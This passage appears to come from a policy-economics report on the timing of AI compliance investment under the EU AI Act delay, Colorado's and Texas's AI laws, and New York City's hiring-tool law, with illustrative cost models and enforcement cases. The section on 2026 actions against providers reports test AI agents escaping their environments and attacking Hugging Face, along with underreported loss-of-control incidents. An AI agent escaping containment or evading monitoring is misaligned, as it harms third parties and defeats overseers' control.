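The retailer originally had to meet its duties from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on July 27, six days before that deadline, and postponed it to December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It also postponed the deadline for systems built into regulated products as safety components by a year, to August 2, 2028 (Raposo, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

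The European Parliament had adopted the change in June. If the retailer needed six months to train reviewers and arrange log storage with its vendor, it had to start by early February, about four months before the vote, without knowing whether the deadline would move.

Some duties were not postponed. Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including one on emotion recognition in the workplace, and a ninth, on apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent, starts in December 2026. Rules on chatbots applied from August 2026 as planned. According to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026), they require deployers to tell customers about the chatbot. The Act's text puts the main chatbot duty on the provider, but a bank that launches a chatbot under its own name counts as a provider. Data-protection and discrimination law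 applied throughout.

### Who gains from a later deadline

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that support the Act were late. A provider that follows one of these standards can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. This is a safe harbor, meaning conduct that the law treats as sufficient for compliance, or presumes to be. Without the standards, a provider has to guess how much testing or documentation is enough, and may have to redo the work later. A deployer also has to wait until its provider has written the instructions it needs to follow.

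This is a good argument for giving providers more time, but a weaker one for deployers. The Lyon retailer doesn't need a technical standard to train a reviewer, save its logs or tell applicants about the software. Lawmakers could have postponed only the duties that depend on the standards.

The delay also rewarded companies that had not prepared. In the two-year example, the controls cost $1,000,000 and last two years. A company that had them ready in August 2026 will get only eight months of use under the postponed duties, instead of twenty-four. A competitor that had done nothing can pay sixteen months later, which saves it about $119,000 in present value at a 10 percent discount rate.

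The early company may still come out ahead. If its controls prevent $350,000 of losses a year, they save it about $467,000 over those sixteen months, far more than its competitor gains by paying later. But a compliance file that prevents no losses saves the company nothing before the law takes effect.

How much the delay harms applicants depends on what companies do with the extra time. An employer that keeps using an untested tool for another sixteen months would wrongly reject about 133 more people, based on the earlier rate of 100 wrongful rejections a year.

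Raposo dislikes the delay for a different reason. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only give Brussels more time. If that is right, the dispute over the duties will return before December 2027, and companies have reason to wonder whether the date will change again.

### Colorado's first act and its replacement

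Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's first AI act in May 2024, though he said he was "concerned" about its effect on the industry (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The act was due to take effect in February 2026.

In May 2025, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, a US senator, two members of Congress and Denver's mayor asked the legislature to postpone the Colorado AI Act until January 2027, according to xAI's (2026) complaint challenging the law. Lawmakers considered several rewrites in a special session that year, but the only change they agreed on was moving the date to June 30, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

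In March 2026 a working group backed by the governor published a plan to replace much of the act. Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, about six weeks before the old act was due to start. The new act begins on January 1, 2027, the month Polis and Weiser had asked for in 2025. A company that followed the news that year had good reason to doubt that the first act would start as planned, since Weiser, who would enforce it, was asking for more time.

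The new act drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programs, along with the duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado enacts new ADMT law replacing Colorado AI Act* adds that companies no longer have to report risks of discrimination to the attorney general.

The new act imposes fewer duties but covers a wider range of technology. It applies to software that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking or recommendation about someone, not only to "high-risk" AI systems. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Mintz, companies will have to review their lists of AI tools in detail to see which ones the act covers.

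| Early work by a deployer | Under the 2024 act | Under the 2026 act | Value now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of AI tools and the decisions they affect | Needed to find high-risk systems | Needed to find covered tools, under a different test | Useful once the company has sorted the list again |
| Impact assessment | Required | Not required | Useful if it uncovered a problem |
| Risk-management program | Required | Not required | Little under this act, but it may support a defense in Texas |
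| Procedure for reporting discrimination to the state | Required | Not required | None, though the monitoring behind it may still help |
| Notices to applicants | Required | Required, with a short notice before use and an explanation after a rejection | Useful after rewriting |
| Human review of rejections | Required where technically feasible | Required where commercially reasonable | Useful |
| Records | Required, mainly for impact assessments | Required, to demonstrate compliance | Useful, though the contents may differ |

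The list of tools, the human review and the records were mostly reusable controls, while the reporting procedure and much of the assessment paperwork were rule-specific.

Companies had little reason to buy controls early if those controls were useful only for satisfying one duty. Under the 20 percent late-start premium and 10 percent discount rate used earlier, a company that waits a year pays about 1.09 times today's price in present value, and it pays only if the duty survives. Buying early is therefore cheaper only if the company is more than about 92 percent sure the duty will survive. Few companies could have been that sure about Colorado's impact assessments in 2025.

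The replacement also created some new work. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a rejected applicant can ask how to correct factual errors in the data behind the decision, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Developers must document their tools' intended uses, limitations and categories of training data. Mintz expects vendors across the country to start supplying this information because their Colorado customers will ask for it, which could make a deployer's preparation cheaper.

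Some early compliance work could create a new legal risk. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC has proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" an AI model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's. The warning matters more for an employer that adjusts its tool's scores after a bias test than for one that only runs the test, since the test only measures outputs.

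### Final rules six weeks before the start

Colorado's attorney general adopted the final rules on November 19, 2026, 43 days before the act took effect, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The October draft presumed that a score had influenced a decision only if the decision agreed with the score. In Staney's account of the final version, the presumption applies if the recruiter saw the score. An employer can rebut it with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had and whether they could disagree with the tool.

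Many employers may lack that evidence. Staney, who writes about recruiting, thinks most hiring teams have never written down what their human review involves.

At the October 26 hearing, technology and banking groups objected to the tight schedule and to possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* (2026). Crenshaw asked for the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules or, failing that, for a grace period or staggered dates. Crenshaw also objected to draft rules that would require deployers to name every source of personal data and, when they don't hold the relevant data themselves, to list within fifteen days every third party that does.

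EPIC (2026) and two other consumer groups called the draft rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use several provisions to escape responsibility.

Neither side can rely much on the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations." The promise isn't binding and, as Crenshaw complains, it doesn't define those words. Crenshaw wanted the rules to say that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. An employer with minor gaps in its records can probably worry a little less, but it can't tell how many missing notices would count as egregious. Attorney General Weiser can't serve a third consecutive term, so a successor will take over in January 2027 and may have different priorities.

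### A court order that pauses enforcement

For now, a court order protects companies more than the attorney general's promise does. In April 2026, Attorney General Weiser joined a motion in xAI's lawsuit stating that the state did not intend to enforce the act or any replacement until it had finished writing the rules (StateScoop, 2026). The court's order, which Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces, bars the attorney general from starting enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Such an injunction would block enforcement while the case continues. The order covers both the old act and the new one.

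The order gives xAI 28 days after final adoption of the rules to make its request. If the period began on November 19, when the attorney general adopted the rules, it ends on December 17, 2026. xAI had not filed by November 16. EPIC points out that the new act removes many of the provisions xAI challenged, which could make some or all of its claims moot. The order does not say what happens if xAI never files.

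Whether the order applies depends on when a violation happens, not on when the attorney general acts. If the Denver employer sends no notices in January and the court rules in March, the attorney general could not pursue it over the missing January notices even later in the year, unless the court changed the order. The expected penalty under the act for those weeks is therefore close to zero.

But the order does not suspend the employer's duties, and rejected applicants can still sue under older discrimination law. If the court refuses the injunction, the employer has only fourteen days before new violations can lead to enforcement. An employer that needs six months to set up human review, and starts only when the court rules, would be exposed to enforcement for more than five months.

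Colorado's cure period may cover some of that time, but it excludes intentional and repeated violations. It also ends on January 1, 2030, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). Complying late will therefore become riskier in 2030, even if nothing else in the act changes.

### Sixty days to fix a violation in Texas

Texas's broad AI act took effect on January 1, 2026. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company in writing and give it sixty days to fix the violation and make any policy changes needed to prevent another (Cruz Melendez, Levi and colleagues, 2025, *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation*). A company that fails to do so may have to pay $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation.

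The cure period can matter a lot. Suppose a control costs $50,000 now, or $60,000 if rushed. A company without it has a 5 percent chance of being caught during the year with 100 curable violations.

| | Install the control now | Wait and install it only if caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cure period | $50,000 | 5% × ($60,000 + $1,200,000) = $63,000 |
| Cure period, used successfully | $50,000 | 5% × $60,000 = $3,000 |

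Installing the control now is slightly cheaper than waiting if there is no cure period. A cure period makes waiting almost free, because the company pays for the control only if the attorney general notices the problem. As in the two-year example, raising the penalty would not change this, because the company never pays it.

The cure period protects a company less in several situations:

- **It can't fix every violation.** The penalty for an uncurable one is $80,000 to $200,000, and a company can't undo an injury that its chatbot has already encouraged.
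- **Sixty days may be too short.** A continuing violation can cost $2,000 to $40,000 a day. A company that needs 180 days to build its controls could face another 120 days of penalties, or between $240,000 and $4.8 million.
- **It does not prevent an investigation.** A single consumer complaint is enough for the attorney general to demand information about a system, even without reasonable suspicion, according to Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*. The company may have to supply its performance measurements and describe its safeguards.
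- **It applies only to this act.** Federal discrimination law, for example, has no such period for an employer in Dallas.

For that employer, the cure period may matter less than how little the act prohibits. Texas bans using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, so an employer whose tool rejects qualified women by accident has probably not broken the act. The act therefore gives it little reason to test the tool, even without a cure period.

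The act does reward some early work. Cruz Melendez and colleagues say that a company can defend itself if it discovered the violation through its own testing, or if it substantially complies with a recognized framework such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The testing defense gives employers less reason to fear that a bad test result will become evidence against them.

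### When delay invites more delay

One postponement may make another more likely. If companies expect another extension, fewer of them will prepare. As the deadline approaches, more companies will then tell lawmakers that they can't comply, which gives lawmakers a stronger reason to postpone the rules again.

The two-year example shows how this could happen. Suppose the strict rule will apply in the second year unless lawmakers extend the deadline beyond that year. They are 20 percent likely to do so if most companies are ready and 80 percent likely if few are. All companies have the same costs as before.

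| What companies expect | Chance that the rule applies on time | Cost of waiting | Cost of investing now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most others will be ready | 80% | $1,286,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Few others will be ready | 20% | $823,000 | $1,000,000 |

If companies expect one another to prepare, preparing is cheaper than waiting, so most of them do it and the deadline probably holds. Waiting is cheaper if they expect one another to wait, and the deadline then probably moves. The law and the costs are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what companies expect of one another. A single company can't change the outcome much by preparing, because lawmakers look at the whole industry.

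This feedback is inferred rather than measured. There is some evidence that companies wait when a rule might not apply to them, since Dorsey found that coal plants held back when they had a better chance of escaping a rule. It is less clear that unprepared companies cause extensions. Business groups in Colorado argued that they needed more time, but according to xAI's complaint, the officials who asked for a delay in 2025 wanted time to find a better law. The Commission's main reason for postponement was that standards were late. Both governments might have postponed their rules even if every company had been ready.

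A stronger test would use data from before lawmakers announced any change to compare companies' spending with the start date they expected. It would then check whether lawmakers gave more time to the industries that had prepared least. Surveys of readiness alone can't distinguish companies that gambled on a delay from those that had never heard of the law.

If the feedback is real, lawmakers could weaken it by staggering the deadlines. Notices and record-keeping could start on time, as the EU's chatbot rules did, while the harder duties wait for standards. Companies that had prepared would benefit somewhat from their work on the original date, and those that had not would have less to gain from asking for an extension.

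## The first AI enforcement cases

Colorado's attorney general can't enforce the state's AI act yet, but regulators elsewhere have brought AI cases for years under older laws on consumer protection, discrimination and fraud. The Denver employer can study these cases for clues about how likely enforcement is, what it costs and how much care is enough.

How much other companies can learn from an enforcement case depends on how far it has gone. An investigation shows that a regulator has questions. A complaint gives the regulator's account of the facts, which the accused company may dispute and a court may reject. A settlement also shows what the company agreed to pay and change, but usually only a judgment decides whether it broke the law.

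### Deployers that did not test their tools

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the software had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused customers because of them. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

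The FTC brought its case against Rite Aid without an AI law, relying on a ban on unfair business practices that Congress passed in 1938 and an earlier order that required the company to protect customers' data. According to the FTC, Rite Aid failed to check the facial recognition software's accuracy before using it, keep poor photos out of its database, train its staff properly, or track how often matches were wrong. One supplier had refused to guarantee that its product was accurate, which gave Rite Aid more reason to test it.

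Rite Aid settled, though it disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. The order banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and to test and monitor any similar system it used later. It paid no fine, but it was in bankruptcy, so the outcome is a poor guide to what a financially healthy company would pay.

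The FTC announced the case more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the software. With similar delays, cases about this year's conduct may not appear until 2029 or later, so a year without cases is weaker evidence of a passive regulator than it was in the Bayesian example.

The tutoring company iTutorGroup is a closer match for the Denver employer because its case was about hiring. The EEOC alleged that its application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified Americans. An applicant noticed after sending two applications identical except for the date of birth. The company settled the federal age discrimination case in August 2023. It agreed to pay the rejected applicants $365,000, or at most about $1,800 each, and to adopt new policies and training.

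Other employers could learn little about the standard of care from that case, because they already knew they could not reject everyone over a certain age. A screening tool that disadvantages older applicants through an indirect pattern in its data raises a much harder question.

In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that Earnest's lending model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. She also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. She based the case on the state's consumer protection law and on fair-lending law. Earnest also had to set up regular testing, written policies and a team to oversee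 its algorithms, and report to the attorney general.

Suppose the Denver employer expected a case to cost it $2.5 million, the amount of Earnest's settlement, and could avoid that with a $100,000 testing program. Testing would be worth the cost if the chance of a case were above 4 percent. The real threshold would be lower, because Earnest also had to pay for the controls.

The Rite Aid and Earnest cases are probably the most useful to deployers, because both regulators treated the lack of testing as part of the violation. But according to the regulators, both companies had done little or no testing, so deployers can't learn from either case how accurate a tool must be or how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

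In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada in a claim by a customer, Jake Moffatt. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and the amount is small for an airline, but the reasoning is a warning to companies that hope to avoid liability by blaming their software.

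### False claims about AI

Many of the other settled cases concern companies' claims about AI. These cases are easier for a regulator to win because it can compare an advertisement with the facts without deciding how safe a product should be.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC alleged its accuracy on general text was 53 percent. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC $225,000 and $175,000 over false claims about their use of AI. Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering software to drive-through restaurants, had claimed that its product removed the need for human order-takers, although people still had to help with most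 orders. It settled with the SEC in January 2025 without a fine.

These cases matter to a deployer that makes promises about its own safeguards. If the Denver employer's careers page says that a person reads every application, but nobody reads the rejected ones, the statement may be deceptive. The cheapest way to avoid such a case is to delete the statement. Enforcement against false claims can therefore lead companies to be more honest, or just to make fewer claims, without making their tools safer.

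The FTC can also withdraw an order. In 2024 it reached a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed product reviews from very little information. The FTC objected that customers could use the tool to post fake reviews, and it did not need to show that Rytr itself had lied to anyone. The order barred Rytr from offering any service that generated reviews. In December 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for a review of earlier FTC orders, the commission set the Rytr order aside. It said that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

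A second mover that had removed a similar feature because of the Rytr order would have given up sales unnecessarily. But the FTC's new leadership had finalized the Workado order four months earlier. Regulators of both parties have been willing to bring cases about false statements, so a company should probably give such a case more weight than one about how customers might misuse a product.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

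New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Colorado's new act does not require a bias test. Because New York City's audit summaries are public, rivals can see who has complied.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers soon after enforcement began. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit.

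The other 95 percent were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is correct.

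The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit examined the enforcer, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received only two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline, 75 percent did not reach the right place. The department had found one violation in its review of 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

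A complaint-based system was unlikely to produce many cases, because applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, and failing to give the notice that would tell them is itself one of the violations. The comptroller's findings suggest that the small number of cases is due more to the department's methods than to employers' behavior.

The penalties are not the main weakness, because they add up daily. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $500 for the first and up to $1,500 for each later one. An employer that used such a tool every day for a year could owe as much as $546,500. But if the chance of enforcement were 1 percent, the expected penalty would be only about $5,500. If an audit cost $20,000, the employer would save money by skipping it unless the chance of enforcement exceeded about 3.7 percent.

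Seeing that competitors had posted no audits may have further discouraged employers from doing their own. In Chamley and Gale's model, companies take inaction by others as a bad sign about the investment. An employer that checked its competitors' websites in 2024 and found no audits could reasonably conclude that their lawyers considered the law narrow or the risk small, even if those competitors had also been looking at one another's websites.

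### Actions against AI providers in 2026

After AI models broke out of test environments and attacked other organizations in the summer of 2026, regulators turned their attention to the companies that build the models.

| Date | Action | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 24 | EU AI Office questions providers of general-purpose models | Information request |
| October 14 | Eight states sue OpenAI | Complaints |
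| October 14 | FTC reportedly sends demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Complaint |
| November 19 | New York announces an AI enforcement unit | No case yet |

Accounts date the European requests to either August or September. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says that the European Commission's AI Office sent them on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that they went out that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on August 26. The September date comes from AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which reports a public statement the Commission made on September 1, after sending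 the requests.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It also asked about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. AFP describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation, so they are not findings that anyone broke the law.

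Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries. Providers that had put off these inexpensive early steps were therefore among the first to face formal questions.

The American lawsuits use older laws. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All eight allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and exposing minors to harm. Arizona also accuses it of hiding features that encourage dependence, offering unlicensed medical,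 legal and accounting advice, and concealing the hacking incidents. Arkansas adds claims such as negligence and defective design, and Montana relies partly on its privacy law.

Filing separately lets the states try their cases before local juries instead of negotiating one joint settlement. They want civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so AI companies can't assume that Republican states won't take action against them, whatever the federal government does.

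The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic the same day, according to an Axios report that Zweifel-Keegan cites. In demands of more than 50 pages each, the agency asks the companies for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

California's case is about one attack in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state counted about 700 agents in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

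The California Attorney General argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The Attorney General says that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation.

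California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, and the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once for each defendant, the penalties would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users the same way, they would be $5 billion. The state is also seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged practices, and court orders to stop them. Until a court rules or the parties settle, other companies can learn very little from the case about what a violation costs.

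Companies can learn more about how quickly regulators act. California served its subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later, while the FTC announced its case against Rite Aid more than three years after the company had stopped using the software. But California was responding to an attack that had made headlines around the world, and an ordinary employer's biased screening tool would be unlikely to get the same attention.

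New York's attorney general has created an AI enforcement unit but has not yet announced a target. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reports that the unit will protect residents' safety and privacy from potential harms of AI. Dedicated staff make future cases more likely, but the announcement includes no estimate of how many will involve deployers.

### How far provider cases inform deployers

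In Europe, the two groups mostly answer to different enforcers. The power used for the August requests covers providers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. National authorities will do most of the checks on other AI systems, including the Lyon retailer's CV software. These authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

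Many of those authorities were slow to start. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office is also small. Its unit for evaluating advanced models has 36 people, about one for each company that received a request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The retailer should therefore not treat the requests as a sign that an inspector is about to look at its hiring.

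Some European duties already apply to deployers, though. Since August 2, a shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions for targeted advertising has had to tell them it does so, and Yicai notes that deployers got no grace period for this. The retailer would learn much more from a first fine over a missing notice than from letters to OpenAI.

American deployers have more to learn from the provider cases, because the same attorneys general can sue them under the same consumer protection laws. But an attorney general's willingness to sue OpenAI is weak evidence that they would sue an employer. Suppose an attorney general who is active against deployers is 1.5 times as likely to sue OpenAI as one who is passive. In the Bayesian example, seeing such a suit would raise the probability that the regulator is active from 0.30 to 0.39. Waiting would then cost about $957,000, still less than the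 $1,000,000 cost of investing now.

The standard of care is even harder to transfer. The Denver employer does not run experimental models that can attack other companies, so California's allegations about isolated test environments have little to do with it. The allegations about monitoring are more relevant. California says that OpenAI missed warning signs and learned of the damage from a victim, and the FTC similarly said that Rite Aid had not tracked false matches. A deployer could reasonably conclude that regulators expect it to look for its own errors.

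PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) summarizes one law firm's view that regulators focus on products that claim to replace lawyers, doctors and other licensed professionals, and generally do not object when professionals use AI to assist them. On that view, a clinic whose doctors check an AI tool's suggestions faces less risk than a company that sells the tool as a doctor. But this is the firm's reading of regulators' priorities, which can change, and it gives the clinic no safe harbor.

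Cases against AI providers can also affect the deployers that buy their products. If a court ordered OpenAI to delete data or stop testing new models, businesses that rely on its software might have to change suppliers or redo their own tests. A deployer can prepare for this cheaply by recording which provider each of its tools depends on.

### Did other companies spend more?

Accounts of the 2026 cases describe what regulators did, and sometimes what lawyers recommend, but they do not measure what other companies spent on safety before and after. The cases are also very recent. California's suit was less than three weeks old in early December, too soon for most companies to have rewritten a safety budget.

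A law firm's advice is a poor substitute for spending data, because its clients may ignore it and the firm has an interest in selling compliance work. Choi and colleagues used share prices, which reflect investors' expectations rather than managers' actions.

Even good spending data would be hard to interpret, because the hacking incidents gave companies a reason to act before any regulator did. In a report on August 26, five weeks before California's subpoena, OpenAI acknowledged the failures and said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. If other AI companies tightened their testing in the autumn, they may have been reacting to the attack on Hugging Face, to the lawsuits or to both.

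Older cases offer a cleaner comparison. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition years earlier, and the news in December 2023 was mainly about the FTC's response. A researcher could compare retailers that used the same kind of software with similar retailers that did not, to see whether the first group began testing more after the order. This would be difficult because no regulator collects monthly figures on AI testing like those state agencies collected on paper mills' discharges.

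New York City's law comes closest to providing such figures, because it requires employers to publish their audits. If the city ever announces a large fine, researchers could return to the same 391 websites and count the published audits again.

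## Safety preparation at companies that deploy AI

Outsiders can count published audits, but most of the preparation happens inside the company, and much of it would be useful under almost any law. A full list of the Denver employer's preparations would look roughly like this.

| Preparation | What the employer does | Type | What can slow it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Lists its AI tools and the decisions they affect | Reusable | Departments may have bought tools that nobody recorded |
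| Tests before use | Runs the tool on past applications and studies its errors | Reusable | Someone has to understand the results |
| Logging | Keeps each score, the software version and the data used | Reusable | A year of records takes a year to collect |
| Human review | Trains someone to reread rejections and overrule the tool | Reusable | Hiring and training |
| Supplier terms | Gets the vendor to promise test results, logs and notice of updates | Reusable | The vendor may not renegotiate until the contract ends |
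| Incident response | Decides who can switch the tool off and who contacts the people affected | Reusable | Staff need to practice it |
| Rule-specific paperwork | Prepares the notices, assessments and reports that one law prescribes | Rule-specific | The regulator may not have finished the rules |

The two types are hard to separate. For example, a company can reuse a bias test, but not a report on that test in the format New York City requires.

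Lead times are poorly documented. One practitioner assessed about a dozen deployers over a year and wrote about it for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article reports that teams spend weeks debating whether they count as a provider or a deployer under the EU's AI Act, and then go no further. That debate is only the first step, and later steps depend on one another. Suppose the employer's vendor takes two months to switch on logging, a useful bias test then needs three months of logged applications, and training reviewers on the test results takes another month. Even if nothing goes wrong, it will be six months before anyone reviews a rejection.

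### Splitting the million dollars

In the two-year example, the company had to buy its $1,000,000 of controls as a single package, and waiting was its cheapest choice. Suppose it can instead buy reusable and rule-specific controls separately. The reusable controls cost $400,000 and prevent $300,000 of the yearly loss, while the rule-specific controls cost $600,000 and prevent only $50,000. Everything else stays the same, including the 20 percent late-start premium, so the rule-specific controls would cost $720,000 next year.

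If the company buys the reusable controls now and postpones the others, its expected cost is:

400,000 + 50,000 + [0.31 × 720,000 + 0.69 × 50,000] / 1.1 ≈ $684,000

The first $50,000 is the loss that the missing rule-specific controls would have prevented this year. The table compares this choice with the two earlier options, at both the original probability of a strict rule and the higher probability after an enforcement case (rounded to 0.54).

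| Choice | Cost if p = 0.31 | Cost if p = 0.54 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy everything now | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Postpone everything | $908,000 | $1,085,000 |
| Buy the reusable controls now and postpone the rest | $684,000 | $824,000 |

The reusable controls are worth buying even if the company is certain no rule will ever arrive, because the losses they prevent over two years have a present value of about $573,000. The rule-specific controls are worth buying now only if p is above about 0.83. So the enforcement case that led the undivided company to invest immediately doesn't change what this company should do.

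With these invented figures, splitting is the better choice because the cheaper part prevents most of the loss. At p = 0.31, buying the reusable controls now would still be better if they prevented less, as long as they prevented more than about $163,000 in losses a year.

A long lead time is a bigger threat to this strategy. Suppose the rule-specific controls take six months to build and the strict rule applies at once. Breaking the rule for a year would cost this company $2,700,000 (the earlier $3,000,000 minus the losses its reusable controls prevent), so breaking it for six months would add $1,350,000 to the cost of finishing late. Postponing would then be cheaper only if p were below about 0.27. The company should at least find out how long the rule-specific controls would take to build, which costs very little.

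### A small trial before a large commitment

A company can also spend a little to learn before it spends a lot. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models this choice for AI adoption itself. In the model, a company first decides whether to deploy an AI system in full, run a limited pilot or wait. A year later, it sees how much AI has improved. If it ran a pilot or waited, it can then deploy the system or decide not to.

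A deployed system earns A × k × m a year, where A is the importance of the task, k is the company's own skill at using AI and m is the quality of the AI available. Full deployment has an irreversible cost I. It earns money at once, but the installed system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot costs c and earns nothing, but it raises the company's skill by ℓ. If M is the quality of next year's AI and δ is the discount factor, the two cautious choices are worth:

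Waiting = δ × E[max(AkM − I, 0)]

Pilot = −c + δ × E[max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

E is the average over all possible values of M. The pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the average value the extra skill adds to next year's choice.

Greater uncertainty about M makes both waiting and the pilot more valuable, because the company can drop AI if it disappoints. It doesn't change the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average. Faster expected progress can make deploying now less attractive if the installed system would miss most of it. In one of Tewari's numerical cases, deploying now is worth −0.098 if the system captures 20 percent of later improvement, compared with 0.014 for waiting and 0.117 for the pilot. If the system captures 80 percent, deploying now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

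The numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real companies. Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the subject. The model leaves out regulators and treats what a company learns from a pilot as known in advance, although a company may learn nothing from a real pilot.

Part of this reasoning also applies to safety. The Denver employer could test the tool on last year's applications and find out what data its vendor can supply and which staff can interpret the results. If these steps removed the $120,000 late-start premium on the rule-specific controls in the divided example, they would be worth up to about $34,000 at p = 0.31, and more if they also uncovered errors.

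A company that waits in Tewari's model has no AI running, unlike an employer that already uses its hiring tool. Calling the deployment a "pilot" doesn't protect applicants if the tool's scores affect hiring decisions. Tewari's company can also decline to invest the next year, but once a strict rule applies, the employer can decline only by switching the tool off or breaking the law.

### When each company relies on the other

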